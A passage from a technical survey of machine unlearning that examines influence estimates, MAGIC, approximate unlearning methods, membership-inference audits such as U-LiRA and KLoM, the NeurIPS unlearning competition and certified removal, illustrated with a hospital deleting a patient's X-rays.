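Matching the response function doesn't help someone who has to verify a deletion, because the function takes the trained model's predictions as its reference, and the deleted data helped to form those predictions. In the two-weight example, the response function leaves b at 1, so a model could match it exactly and still contain everything learned from the deleted record. If a provider reports that its influence estimates have a correlation of 0.99 with the truth, an auditor has to ask what the estimates were compared with. Larger deletion requests add a further problem,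 because the linearisation error rose sharply and the warm-start gap widened as Bae and colleagues removed more data.

### The role of training randomness

The near-zero correlations with retraining from scratch may partly reflect noise. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as one draw from a distribution of models. Deleting a single example shifts that distribution only slightly, while two runs on the same data can differ a great deal. A comparison of two runs therefore reveals little about the deletion's effect, which takes many runs to detect. Reusing the same initial weights, as Bae and colleagues did, may not solve this, because Jordan found that training is sensitive to tiny changes.

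This view fits the definition of data removal, which compares distributions of models. It also means that predicting the average effect of a deletion is not enough. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues identified the training example whose removal changed the average prediction most. Removing a different example changed the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run, so it changed the distribution more.

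They predict the new distribution by training several models and shifting each by its own influence estimate. To justify this, they prove that the derivative of the final weights, taken through all the steps of training, approaches the influence function as training gets longer, apart from movement in directions where the loss is flat. The proof allows a non-convex loss but requires step sizes that shrink over time, weights that settle into a local minimum, and a deleted example whose gradient doesn't point along the flat directions. In a regression on the strength of concrete, the correlation between the derivative and the influence function reached about 0.9 late in training.

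That result gives influence functions for deep networks a stronger justification, but it covers only how fast the model's weights begin to change as an example is down-weighted. In the two-weight model, both derivatives approach zero as training continues, even though deleting the record changes b from 1 to 0.

*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya et al., 2025) defines influence through a statistical test. A subset of the data is influential if, when we trained many models with it and many without it, we could easily tell the two groups apart by their losses on some test image. The test involves the same trade-off between false alarms and missed detections that gives ε its meaning, but applies it to one dataset and one measurement instead of the worst case.

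They also show why an average can mislead. Suppose deleting one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while deleting another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same, but a developer who trains once would prefer the first deletion, and one who trains many times and keeps the best model would prefer the second. For training made up of many similar steps, they prove that the trade-off approaches the one for telling apart two normal distributions whose centres are μ standard deviations apart, so μ alone describes the influence. At μ = 1, the best test is right about 69% of the time when both distributions are equally likely.

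Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so Panda and colleagues estimate it from one. After each pass through the data, they compare how closely the test example's gradient aligns with the gradients of batches that include the subset and of batches that don't. They tested this on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, adding 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden to its fine-tuning data. The top 20% of their ranking contained more than 60% of the biased instructions, against 44% for an earlier method called LESS, and their scores varied less between seeds. However, the model trains on the subset throughout the run, so none of the measurements come from a model that never saw it. The method can help find suspicious data, but it can't replace retraining as evidence that the data's influence is gone.

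### Differentiating through the whole training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) handles randomness by fixing the initial weights and the order of the data. The question is then how one particular model would have turned out if the same training run had left out certain examples. Unlike a question about a new run with unknown seeds, this has a single correct answer.

Training is a chain of steps, each of which computes new weights from the old weights and a batch of data. MAGIC works backwards along that chain:

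1. Choose a query, such as the loss on one test image, and compute its gradient with respect to the final weights.
2. For the last training step, compute how the query would change if each example in the batch counted slightly less.
3. Convert the gradient with respect to the weights after that step into the gradient with respect to the weights before it.
4. Repeat for every earlier step, and add up each example's contributions.

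The result is the exact derivative of the query with respect to each example's weight in training. Computing it doesn't require an inverse Hessian or assume that training has finished. But using it to predict the effect of deleting an example still requires assuming that the derivative stays constant as the example's weight falls to zero.

Researchers test such predictions with the linear datamodeling score. They draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, and retrain the model with each subset removed in turn. For each subset, they also predict the result on a query by adding up the scores of the deleted examples. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual results, averaged over queries. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines the actual result as an average over training randomness,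 whereas Ilyas and Engstrom keep the randomness fixed.

MAGIC was tested on deletions of random 1% subsets of the training data. For a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it scored 0.96, while the best earlier methods scored about 0.25. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, it scored 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also close to the true losses in absolute terms. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the earlier methods, because they are designed to predict the average over many runs, not the result of one. Still, MAGIC's scores show that the effects of small random deletions in deep networks are predictable, and that much of the earlier failure came from poor approximations of the derivative.

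Accuracy declines as deletions grow. Ilyas and Engstrom report a clear loss by 20%, but the decline can start earlier. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) measured MAGIC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 0.91 at 1% deletions and 0.78 at 5%. For a language model fine-tuned on short stories, its accuracy stayed above 0.99 at both sizes.

### What the accuracy costs

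In practice, each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. If the hospital wants to know how deleting a patient's forty X-rays would change the classifier's loss on each of them, the forty queries take as much computation as 120 to 200 training runs. Retraining once without her images would answer all forty exactly. MAGIC saves computation only when the hospital wants to compare many possible deletions, because the scores for a query give a prediction for any subset of the data.

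The provider also needs the original data, its order and enough saved weights to reconstruct every step. Training has to be smooth, meaning a small change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. A simple workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the effect of data used before that point.

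Long runs also create a numerical problem. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In an 86-million-parameter model, the gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵², and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the gradient kept the scores finite, but their linear datamodeling scores were only 0.17 and 0.22 on two seeds, which Lee and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. When they applied MAGIC only to windows of 100 steps in a 152-million-parameter model, it scored 0.86 to 0.99. So the method may suit a provider removing data from a short fine-tuning stage, but these results don't support using it for a full pretraining run.

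Chen and colleagues reduce the cost when there are many queries. The backward computation is linear, so a single pass can carry a weighted mixture of queries instead of one. Their method SPELL chooses a series of mixtures and estimates the scores for every query from the results, with one extra forward computation per backward pass. For 500 queries and 1% deletions, they obtained these linear datamodeling scores:

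| Backward passes | CIFAR-10 | Short stories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (full MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Reducing the number of passes tenfold therefore loses more than half of the correlation. Their other method, MAGE, is designed to reproduce the whole table of scores with as little numerical error as possible. With 50 passes on CIFAR-10, its relative error was 0.49, against 0.84 for SPELL, but its linear datamodeling score was lower than SPELL's, at 0.24. Queries with large effects account for most of the numerical error, so a method can reduce that error while doing badly on many other queries. An auditor concerned with one patient's images would need accuracy on those queries.

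MAGIC's first-order assumption limits how accurate its predictions can be, and more computation can't remove that limit. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proposes a way around it. Alongside training, the provider computes random summaries of higher-order derivatives, which capture how the rate of change changes and how deletions interact. If those higher-order terms shrink fast enough, a condition Gunn calls stability, the provider can make the prediction error as small as it likes, but a ten times smaller error requires roughly a hundred times as much computation and storage. Like SISA, the scheme has to be in place before training starts. The evidence for stability so far comes from a few experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model.

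### From random deletions to a chosen forget set

MAGIC's high scores come from random deletions, but real requests are not random. A random 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images scattered across all ten classes, and the model can learn most of the same things from similar images that remain. A clinic that withdraws its records may remove nearly every example of a rare condition. Gunn warns that tests on random changes may miss cases like this, where many closely related examples are removed.

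Adding up individual scores is a poor way to predict the joint effect of removing several training points, for the same reason that influence functions underestimate the effect of removing several copies of one point. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that very different joint effects can have the same individual scores, and therefore the same additive predictions.

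A single unusual record can cause the same failure. Suppose the two-weight model trains for 50 steps with a step size of 0.1. Then b reaches 0.995, and its exact derivative with respect to the second record's weight is only 0.029. MAGIC would predict that deleting the record lowers b to about 0.97, but the true value is 0. Halving the record's weight only slows the fitting, and b would still reach 0.92. Nearly all of the drop happens as the weight falls from half to zero, and the exact derivative at full weight reflects almost none of it.

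Lee and colleagues tested chosen deletions in a real network by continuing to train a model that was beginning to learn arithmetic, each time without one whole family of training text, such as worked examples or code. Each deletion removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks of text. The model solved 148 of 200 new problems after a random deletion of that size, but none after the worked examples were removed. Adding up the MAGIC scores of the worked examples would have predicted little effect, because strongly helpful and strongly harmful blocks cancelled out, leaving an average close to zero. The comparison isn't exact, since the scores came from a window of 100 steps while the deletions lasted for eight passes through the data. The worked examples also had the same format as the test problems, which may explain part of the drop.

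Rankings of individual blocks also failed to carry over to another run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was at most 0.09. A provider that has lost the records of its original run therefore can't retrain with new seeds and use the new scores for the old model.

Some evaluations do include chosen sets. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested clusters of similar examples and sets drawn from the highest-ranked examples, but only in logistic regression. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) combines the linear datamodeling score with a test that removes the examples ranked as most important for a prediction. A hospital could test forget sets that resemble its real requests, such as one clinic's records or all cases of a rare disease, by retraining without each set and reporting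 how far the predicted losses were from the actual ones. This test is especially important if the hospital then uses the predictions as targets for unlearning.

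## Do approximately unlearned models pass for retrained ones?

Most approximate unlearning methods for neural networks start from the trained weights and train a little longer, with a loss designed to weaken the forget set's influence. They don't predict what a retrained model would do. This extra training doesn't guarantee that the influence is gone, so researchers check whether a test can distinguish the result from a retrained model. Weak tests have made several of these methods look better than they are.

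### What each method optimises

The simplest method continues training on the retain set alone and relies on a network's tendency to forget what later training doesn't reinforce. However, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attribute-to-Delete* that once the original training has minimised a model's loss on the forget set, more training on the retain set hardly changes its predictions on the forget set. The two-weight model was an extreme case of this. Some variants first reset the last few layers to random values, but the earlier layers still keep whatever they learned from the forget set.

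Gradient ascent moves the weights in the direction that increases the loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit, so the method has no natural stopping point and can ruin the model if it runs too long. A combined version, NegGrad+, minimises

(loss on the retain set) − c × (loss on the forget set),

where c sets the balance between the two.

SCRUB measures how far the updated model's predictions are from the original model's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Some training steps increase this divergence on the forget set, while others reduce it on the retain set, along with the ordinary loss. An optional last stage, called rewinding, selects from the weights saved during training those whose error rate on the forget set is closest to the error rate on similar images the model never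 saw.

The sparsity method fine-tunes the model on the retain set with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to zero. Its developers found that approximate unlearning generally works better on sparse networks.

None of these methods has a target for how far each prediction should move. Suppose the trained classifier has a loss of 0.01 on two of the patient's X-rays, one ordinary and one showing a rare deformity. A retrained classifier would have a loss of about 0.02 on the ordinary X-ray, because thousands of others resemble it, but about 1.5 on the rare one. The update should therefore barely change the loss on the first and greatly raise it on the second. Georgiev and colleagues call the lack of such targets the missing targets problem. Rewinding supplies a target only for the average over the forget set. When Georgiev and colleagues tracked individual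 images during SCRUB, different images came closest to their retrained values at different times, and many then overshot.

### One rule for all examples, or one for each

The usual check is a population test, which applies one rule to every example. In the version by SCRUB's developers, the auditor collects the unlearned model's outputs on the forget set and on similar images that were not in the training data. The auditor trains a simple classifier on half of the outputs from each group to tell the two groups apart, then measures its accuracy on the other half. If unlearning worked, the accuracy should be about 50%.

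A per-example test asks how this particular image scores in models that unlearned it and in models that never saw it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, adapted an existing membership test for this purpose and called it U-LiRA. For a single image it works as follows:

1. Train many models on random datasets that include the image, unlearn it from each, and record the probability p that each model then gives to the correct label.
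2. Train many models without the image and record the same probability.
3. Convert every p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1 and makes the scores closer to a bell curve.
4. Fit one normal distribution to the scores of the unlearned models and another to those of the retrained models.
5. Compute the score of the model under audit. Divide its density under the "unlearned" distribution by its density under the "retrained" one.

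A ratio above 1 is evidence that the model once trained on the image. Suppose the rare X-ray scores 3 on average in unlearned models and 1 in retrained ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The hospital's model gives the correct label a probability of 92.4%, which converts to a score of 2.5. At that score, the density is 0.352 for unlearned models and 0.130 for retrained ones, so the ratio is about 2.7. An auditor who started at even odds should now be 73% sure that the hospital's model trained on the X-ray, which is the largest shift that ε = 1 permits when δ = 0.

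Now suppose that unlearning overshot on the ordinary X-ray, which scores 1 on average in unlearned models but 3 in retrained ones. If the auditor pools the two X-rays, the unlearned and retrained scores have the same distribution, half centred on 1 and half on 3, so no single rule can tell them apart with better than 50% accuracy. A separate rule for each X-ray, with a threshold at 2, is right 84% of the time. A provider that adjusts an update until the average looks right may therefore pass a population test because its errors cancel out.

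### What the stronger test found

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For each classifier, they drew 40 forget sets of 200 images from one class and unlearned each set separately, which gave 10,240 unlearned models per method. They tuned every method's settings and discarded runs that failed the method's own success criteria. Half of the models served as references and half as targets. For each of the 5,000 images in the class, they had 128 reference models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it. To save computation, they took the second group from models that had unlearned other images instead of retraining new ones.

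With no unlearning, the population test and U-LiRA were both over 78% accurate. After SCRUB or the sparsity method, the two strongest unlearning methods, the population test's accuracy fell below 55%, which looks close to success because guessing would score 50%. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, so a population score of 55% would correspond to roughly 60–65% on U-LiRA. The population test did worse even though it could learn its rule from the model under attack, while U-LiRA had to rely on other models. Both tests ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so the population test may be good enough for choosing between methods, but it is a poor basis for telling a patient that her data is gone.

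The classifiers were only 73% accurate, because each trained on half the data without the usual random crops and flips. Such models tend to overfit, which makes membership easier to detect, so the scores could be lower for a well-regularised model. The gap between the two tests is more important than the scores themselves.

Protection also varied between images. For each image, Hayes and colleagues compared U-LiRA's estimated probability of membership before and after unlearning. Most methods lowered it for a large share of the forget set, but every method raised it for some images. The result for a given image also depended on chance. One image had an average membership probability above 0.9 after SCRUB, yet in 10 of 100 unlearned models that differed only in the order of the training batches, the test wrongly concluded that the image had never been in training.

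An average over the forget set can hide a few images that are still easy to identify. Suppose a test is 52% accurate over 200 removed images. An auditor would normally put that down to chance, since the standard error for 200 guesses is 3.5 percentage points. The test could be right 52% of the time on every image, or it could be guessing on 190 images and identifying the other 10 correctly 90% of the time, because (190 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.9)/200 = 0.52. If we convert accuracy into a lower limit on ε, as Sarmasarkar and colleagues do in their audit, 52% gives 0.08 and 90% gives 2.2, assuming equal error rates and δ = 0. The ten patients behind those images have far less protection than the average implies. An auditor can discover this only by repeating the test on each image over many models.

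Hayes and colleagues repeated the comparison on PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary question-and-answer pairs plus 300 planted ones: 100 random strings, 100 invented private details and 100 false or hostile answers. They then tried to unlearn each planted group, either by gradient ascent or by fine-tuning on other data. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at about 80% or more for the private details and the false answers, while the population test again suggested much better protection. For the random strings, U-LiRA's accuracy fell sharply after two passes, then recovered because the losses on the strings had become high enough to identify them.

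Hayes and colleagues tried to stop unlearning each of the random strings at the right moment. They left a string out of further unlearning once its probability had dropped to the average for models that never saw it. U-LiRA still identified the strings with over 75% accuracy. Many strings kept becoming less probable after they were left out, probably because the model was learning to assign a high loss to any random string.

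Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* that unlearning new data could significantly change how completely a model had unlearned previous batches. A hospital whose model passes a test after one patient's request would therefore need to test that patient's images again after the next request. They also found that almost all the approximate methods they tested worked better for some groups of data than for others.

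### Harm to the people who stay

Unlearning can also make it easier to tell who is still in the training data. Hayes and colleagues found that U-LiRA's membership predictions had higher confidence for over half the retained images they examined after SCRUB or the sparsity method, and for nearly 70% after NegGrad+. They suggest that fine-tuning on the retain set makes the model overfit to it. In the hospital's case, one patient's withdrawal could make it easier for an outsider to confirm that another patient's X-ray was used.

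Retraining doesn't necessarily avoid this. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, used full retraining as the unlearning method and applied a population test to the retained images of CIFAR-10. The test identified 80.27% of them as training data before the removal and 90.87% after. These percentages don't include false alarms, so part of the increase could come from the test labelling more images as training data in general.

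An attacker with access to both the old and the new model can learn more by comparing their outputs. Fu and colleagues trained a classifier to sort images into forgotten, retained and never seen. It was 95.6% accurate on a dataset of small photographs, even though the unlearning method, SISA, is exact. Exact removal can't stop someone who kept the old model's outputs from noticing that they have changed, so a provider that publishes both versions may reveal who asked for their data to be deleted.

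The harm matters most when the provider has promised the remaining people a specific level of privacy. Gu, He and Chen (2025), in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, trained classifiers with differential privacy at ε = 2 and then applied three approximate unlearning methods. All three pushed some retained images past the promised limit, and they pushed more past it when the forget set contained the images easiest to identify. Earlier researchers called this the privacy onion effect, because removing the most exposed layer of examples exposes the layer beneath.

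### Giving the update a target

Attribute-to-Delete predicts the missing targets. Georgiev and colleagues first tested an idealised case in which the provider already has a retrained model's outputs, though not its weights. They fine-tuned the trained model to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and these targets, on the forget set and a small sample of the retain set. This "oracle matching" came close to the retrained models with less than 5% of the computation of retraining. Retraining took more than 60% of a full run to do as well on the forget set. Once the model's outputs on an image reached their targets, they mostly stayed there, so the stopping time mattered much less than it did for SCRUB.

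A provider with those outputs would already have retrained, so the practical version replaces them with predictions:

target for image x = current output for x − sum of β_i(x) over every example i in the forget set.

Here β_i(x) estimates how much training on example i adds to the model's output for x. To find these numbers, Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 models on random halves of the data and fitted a linear regression that predicts the output from which examples were in the training set. They call the regression a datamodel and the whole method datamodel matching.

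They evaluated it with a measure called KLoM (KL divergence of margins). For each image, they took 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models and recorded the margin, which measures how strongly a model prefers the correct class to the others. They sorted each group's margins into 20 bins and computed

KLoM = Σ p_k ln(p_k/q_k),

where p_k is the share of retrained models in bin k and q_k is the share of unlearned models. A score of 0 means that the two histograms match. An empty bin counts as 0.00001, which limits the score to about 12. Georgiev and colleagues report the 95th percentile as well as the mean, so a small group of badly unlearned images can't disappear into the average as easily.

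KLoM also detects a failure that U-LiRA can miss. Suppose an update ruins the classifier so that it gives every image the same score. U-LiRA then can't distinguish forgotten images from images the model never saw, so its accuracy falls to 50%, the same result as for perfect unlearning. Georgiev and colleagues came close to this when they used gradient ascent with too large a step size. U-LiRA's accuracy fell nearly to 50%, while the model's accuracy on new images dropped by about 20%. KLoM would give the ruined model a very poor score because it compares that model with working retrained ones.

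On CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, datamodel matching scored close to full retraining and beat all the earlier methods, which often did worse than leaving the model unchanged. The forget sets included random images and groups of similar ones, such as dogs facing the same way. For random sets, it was enough to know each image's effect on the model's output for that same image. This was not enough for groups of similar images, because the predictions also had to include each image's effect on the others.

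On some retained images, the updated models' outputs still differed from those of retrained models, perhaps because the fine-tuning reversed some of the original overfitting. For one group of 100 similar images, the updated models were 89.9% accurate and the retrained ones 88.5%, which is still a mismatch, even though a provider would welcome the higher accuracy.

The comparison leaves out the computation needed to estimate the datamodels, which a provider has to do only once. Georgiev and colleagues found that training 1,000 models, each on half the data, was enough for effective unlearning. That takes about as much computation as 500 full training runs. If each request then takes 5% of a retraining run, the provider saves computation only after about 526 requests. A faster estimator based on influence functions used a thousand times less computation, and its results were worse than the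 regression's but still better than those of the older methods.

Georgiev and colleagues could trust their KLoM scores because they compared the updated models with models they had retrained. If a hospital skipped the retraining and checked its update against the datamodel's own predictions, the check would be circular, like using an influence function to verify its own estimates.

### The NeurIPS competition

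In 2023 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted the first public competition on unlearning, with 1,121 teams. Entrants received a model that estimated age from photographs of faces, and they had to remove the influence of some people's data from it in about a fifth of the time retraining would take. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the scoring and the results.

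The organisers compared 512 unlearned with 512 retrained models on every image in the forget set. For each image, they tried many thresholds for separating the two groups and kept the one that gave the largest estimate of ε. An image's points halved with each additional 0.5 of ε. They averaged the points over the forget set and lowered the result if the unlearned models were less accurate than the retrained ones.

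Here, scores are calculated for each person separately but then averaged again. In the earlier example, the ten exposed images have an ε of 2.2 and would each get a sixteenth of the full points. If the other 190 got full points, the forget set would still score more than 95% of the maximum. The competition's score is useful for ranking methods, but an auditor would need the individual values behind it.

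Most of the leading entries reset some layers or added random noise to the weights, then trained on the retain set to recover accuracy. Several beat established methods, including SCRUB, on the competition's score. The entry with the best forgetting score set 99% of the weights to zero and lost the most points for accuracy. Triantafillou and colleagues note that the entrants had developed their methods to do well on this score, while the older methods may have had other aims. When they applied the methods to a dataset of handwritten characters with little or no retuning, only some of the top entries still beat the older methods.

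They also examined a popular shortcut, comparing the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. Fine-tuning did badly by this measure, with 93.6% accuracy against 85.6% for retraining. But several methods with similar accuracy gaps had very different forgetting scores. A model can classify as many images correctly as a retrained model and still treat each one differently.

To limit computation, the competition started every unlearning run from a single trained model. This underestimated one of the top methods, because that method adds no random noise of its own and its results varied too little from one starting point. Smaller savings, such as reusing the same pool of original and retrained models across repetitions, left the scores and the ranking about the same. The most rigorous version trains 1,024 new original models and 1,024 new retrained models in each of 20 repetitions,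 or about 41,000 training runs from scratch. A provider can't justify this for one request. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that a provider could spread the work over many requests, but only with strong evidence that a method's performance doesn't change unexpectedly on new forget sets.

### Testing with fewer reference models

More recent tests are designed to avoid most of this training. Gu and colleagues train one reference model with the image and one without it. They make 100 altered copies of the image by flipping, rotating and shifting it, and use the scores on these copies to estimate the two distributions. On CIFAR-10, this took 0.53 hours of processor time per image, compared with 4.76 hours for the full likelihood-ratio test. It also detected slightly more training images at a false-alarm rate of 1% (10.3% against 9.7%).

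The altered copies show how one model's score varies with small changes to an image, while the full test measures how the score varies between training runs. These results suggest that the two may be similar for ordinary models, but unlearning can change one without the other. The test's "with" model has also trained on the image without unlearning it, so the test can detect an image that still looks like training data but may miss one whose loss the update has raised too far. The savings apply only to a single yes-or-no answer. Gu and colleagues still trained 500 models to estimate the risk to each image.

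Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, avoid reference models altogether. Their test passes three groups of examples through the unlearned model: data that is still in the training set, data that never was, and the forget set. It records the model's internal features for each group and treats those of the forget set as a mixture,

forget set ≈ (1 − ρ) × training data + ρ × unseen data.

If a feature averages 4 on training data, 2 on unseen data and 2.2 on the forget set, ρ is 0.9, which Sun and colleagues would read as 90% forgotten. The actual method also uses the spread of the features, and it resamples the forget set to give a range for ρ. This range doesn't include the variation between training runs.

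However, ρ describes only the group as a whole. A value of 0.95 for 200 images could mean that ten are untouched or that all 200 retain a slight trace. The mixture assumption is also questionable, since Sun and colleagues themselves argue that unlearned examples occupy different positions from unseen ones. For example, an image whose loss is far too high resembles neither component of the mixture.

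Comparing the forget set with unseen data is also unreliable when the forget set is unusual, and population tests have the same weakness. If a clinic withdraws nearly every case of a rare disease, even a perfectly retrained classifier will produce different outputs for those X-rays than for typical unseen ones. The test could then report incomplete removal even though the model retains nothing from the withdrawn cases.

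Saving computation on the reference models can also weaken the likelihood ratio. U-LiRA fits normal curves because a few hundred scores are too few to estimate an arbitrary shape reliably, but unlearning can distort the shape of the scores. For one CIFAR-10 image in Hayes and colleagues' experiments, the normal curves gave an accuracy of 50.1%, while a method that followed the actual shape of the scores gave 55.6%. In an artificial example with two peaks, the figures were about 58% and nearly 80%. A provider that knows which test the auditor will use could exploit this, since it can reshape a model's scores this way without retraining.

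## Does a mathematical certificate of unlearning hold for deep networks?

Certified unlearning comes with a proof that, under stated assumptions, the unlearned model is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from one trained without the forget set. This guarantee limits how well any test can tell the two models apart, whereas a likelihood-ratio test may miss traces of the forget set that a better test would find. Researchers first proved such results for simple models like logistic regression, and several of the assumptions fail in deep networks.

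### Hiding the error of a Newton step

A Newton step usually brings the weights close to their retrained values without matching them exactly, and even a small difference can reveal a deletion. Suppose the two-weight model trains with weight decay, so that retraining without the second record always gives b = 0. If an update leaves b at 0.001, anyone who sees that value can tell that the record was once in the training data.

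Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, hide the remaining error with random noise:

1. Before training, the provider draws a random vector r, with one normally distributed number of standard deviation σ for each weight, and adds r · θ to the training loss.
2. When a deletion request arrives, the provider takes a Newton step on the loss of the retain set.
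3. The provider calculates an upper limit on the length of u, the gradient that remains after the step. A retrained model would have u = 0.

The noise works because the updated weights would be the exact minimum if the random vector had been r − u instead of r. So retraining could have produced the same weights from a slightly different random draw. If σ is much larger than the length of u, the two draws are almost equally likely, and the weights reveal little about which procedure produced them. The noise has to be

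σ = (limit on the length of u) × √(2 ln(1.5/δ)) / ε.

For logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1, the limit after one deletion is 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the weight decay. With a million examples and λ = 0.001, the limit is about 1, so ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 require a σ of about 4.4. Lowering λ to 0.0001 raises the required σ a hundredfold. Guo and colleagues also derive a limit from the actual training data, and in their test on handwritten digits this limit was several orders of magnitude lower. The limits for successive deletions add up, and the provider has to retrain once the total is too large for the chosen σ.

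They tried this on a million scene images, training linear classifiers on features from an existing public network. Adding enough noise to support over 10,000 deletions lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%, and each removal took less than 1/250 of the computation of retraining. In the digits test, removing oddly shaped digits required the largest updates and so used the most of the noise budget.

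In *Remember What You Want to Forget*, Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) add the noise during unlearning instead of training. Their method needs only stored summary statistics, not the training data. They count how many examples a provider can delete before the expected loss on new data rises more than 0.01 above the best possible. For convex losses with n training examples and d weights, their method can delete up to about n/d^(1/4) examples, while general methods based on differential privacy guarantee only about n/d^(1/2). With 10,000 weights, that is a tenth of the data instead of a hundredth, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

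The certificate compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same unlearning procedure with nothing to delete, rather than with an ordinary retrained model. Both models have therefore received the same kind of noise. A procedure that replaced every weight with pure noise would satisfy this definition perfectly, with ε = 0, so a provider has to report the model's accuracy alongside ε.

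The noise can also become too large when a model has about as many weights as training examples. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) concludes that one Newton step is not enough in this setting, even for a single deletion. For m deletions and t Newton steps, the required noise scales like (m³/n)^(2^(t−2)), where n is the number of training examples. For one deletion from 10,000 examples, this term falls from 0.01 with one step to 0.0001 with two, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Pandey and colleagues proved that one step can be enough, but they used a different definition of certification.

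### What a provider can check in a deep network

To calculate the noise, a provider needs numbers that describe the loss at every set of weights the proof covers, not only at the trained weights.

| Condition | Logistic regression | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Each example's gradient stays below a known limit | Follows from limiting the length of the inputs | Measurable at given weights, and clipping can enforce it |
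| Training reached a minimum | Measurable | The gradient is measurable, but training often stops early |
| The loss curves upwards by a known amount in every direction | Weight decay guarantees it | Usually false |
| The gradient changes no faster than a known rate (smoothness) | Calculus gives the rate | Sampling can't establish it, and it fails for activation functions with kinks |
| The curvature changes no faster than a known rate | Calculus gives the rate | Sampling can't establish it |

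Sampling fails for the last two conditions because the proof needs an upper limit. If a provider measures the rate at a million points and the highest value is 50, the rate may still be 5,000 at a point it didn't try. The provider can put 50 into the formula for the noise, but the resulting ε is an estimate, not a guarantee.

The lack of a single minimum is an even bigger problem for the certificate. In the two-weight model without weight decay, the gradient on the remaining record is already zero when the provider deletes the second record. A provider that applied the certificate's formula anyway would calculate u = 0 and add no noise, although b would still be 1. This couldn't happen with a strongly convex loss, because only the retrained weights would have a zero gradient on the remaining record.

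Flat directions also make the Newton step unreliable. With a curvature of 0.0001, a gradient of 0.01 moves a weight by 100. *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?* (Bui et al., 2026) reports that near-zero curvatures worsen Newton unlearning in trained networks, including language models, and proposes a different form of regularisation. This regularisation may improve the update, but it doesn't supply the missing constants for Guo and colleagues' certificate.

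The hospital could avoid this problem by keeping the private data out of the deep part of the network. It could take a network trained on public photographs and retrain only its last layer on X-rays. The last layer is then a logistic regression, and the certificate covers every weight that the patients' images affected. If the earlier layers have to learn from X-rays too, the hospital can train them with differential privacy and add their ε to that of the last layer. Guo and colleagues tried this on pictures of house numbers. At a total ε of about 0.1, the combination was 71.2% accurate, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

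### Clipped noisy fine-tuning

A provider can also get a certificate without knowing anything about the loss. In output perturbation, the provider shrinks the vector of weights to a length of at most C₀ and adds normally distributed noise to every weight. Any two shrunken models are at most 2C₀ apart, so enough noise hides which of them the provider started from. But with C₀ = 20, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise has a standard deviation of about 194 per weight, so it would be far larger than the weights themselves.

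Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, spread the noise over several steps of fine-tuning on the retain set. After shrinking the weights, the provider repeats the update

θ_new = θ − γ(clipped gradient + λθ) + noise,

where γ is the step size, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and clipping keeps the length of the gradient below C₁.

These steps remove information by making the hospital's model harder to distinguish from a model trained without the patient and put through the same steps. Weight decay pulls both models' weights towards zero, which brings the models closer together. At each step, the clipped gradients can push them apart by at most 2γC₁, and the noise obscures the remaining gap. No step uses the patient's images, so later steps can't recover information that the noise has hidden. For the same reason, the provider can then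 fine-tune normally on the retain set without weakening the certificate.

A second version of the method clips the weights instead of the gradients at every step. It can need fewer noisy steps, but may have to add more noise to each step when the step size is small.

Neither proof requires convexity or smoothness, and the original training can use any algorithm. The provider chooses the limits in the proofs, so it doesn't have to estimate them. The proofs still assume that deletion requests don't depend on earlier versions of the model, as with SISA. The provider must also have identified the whole forget set and actually added the noise.

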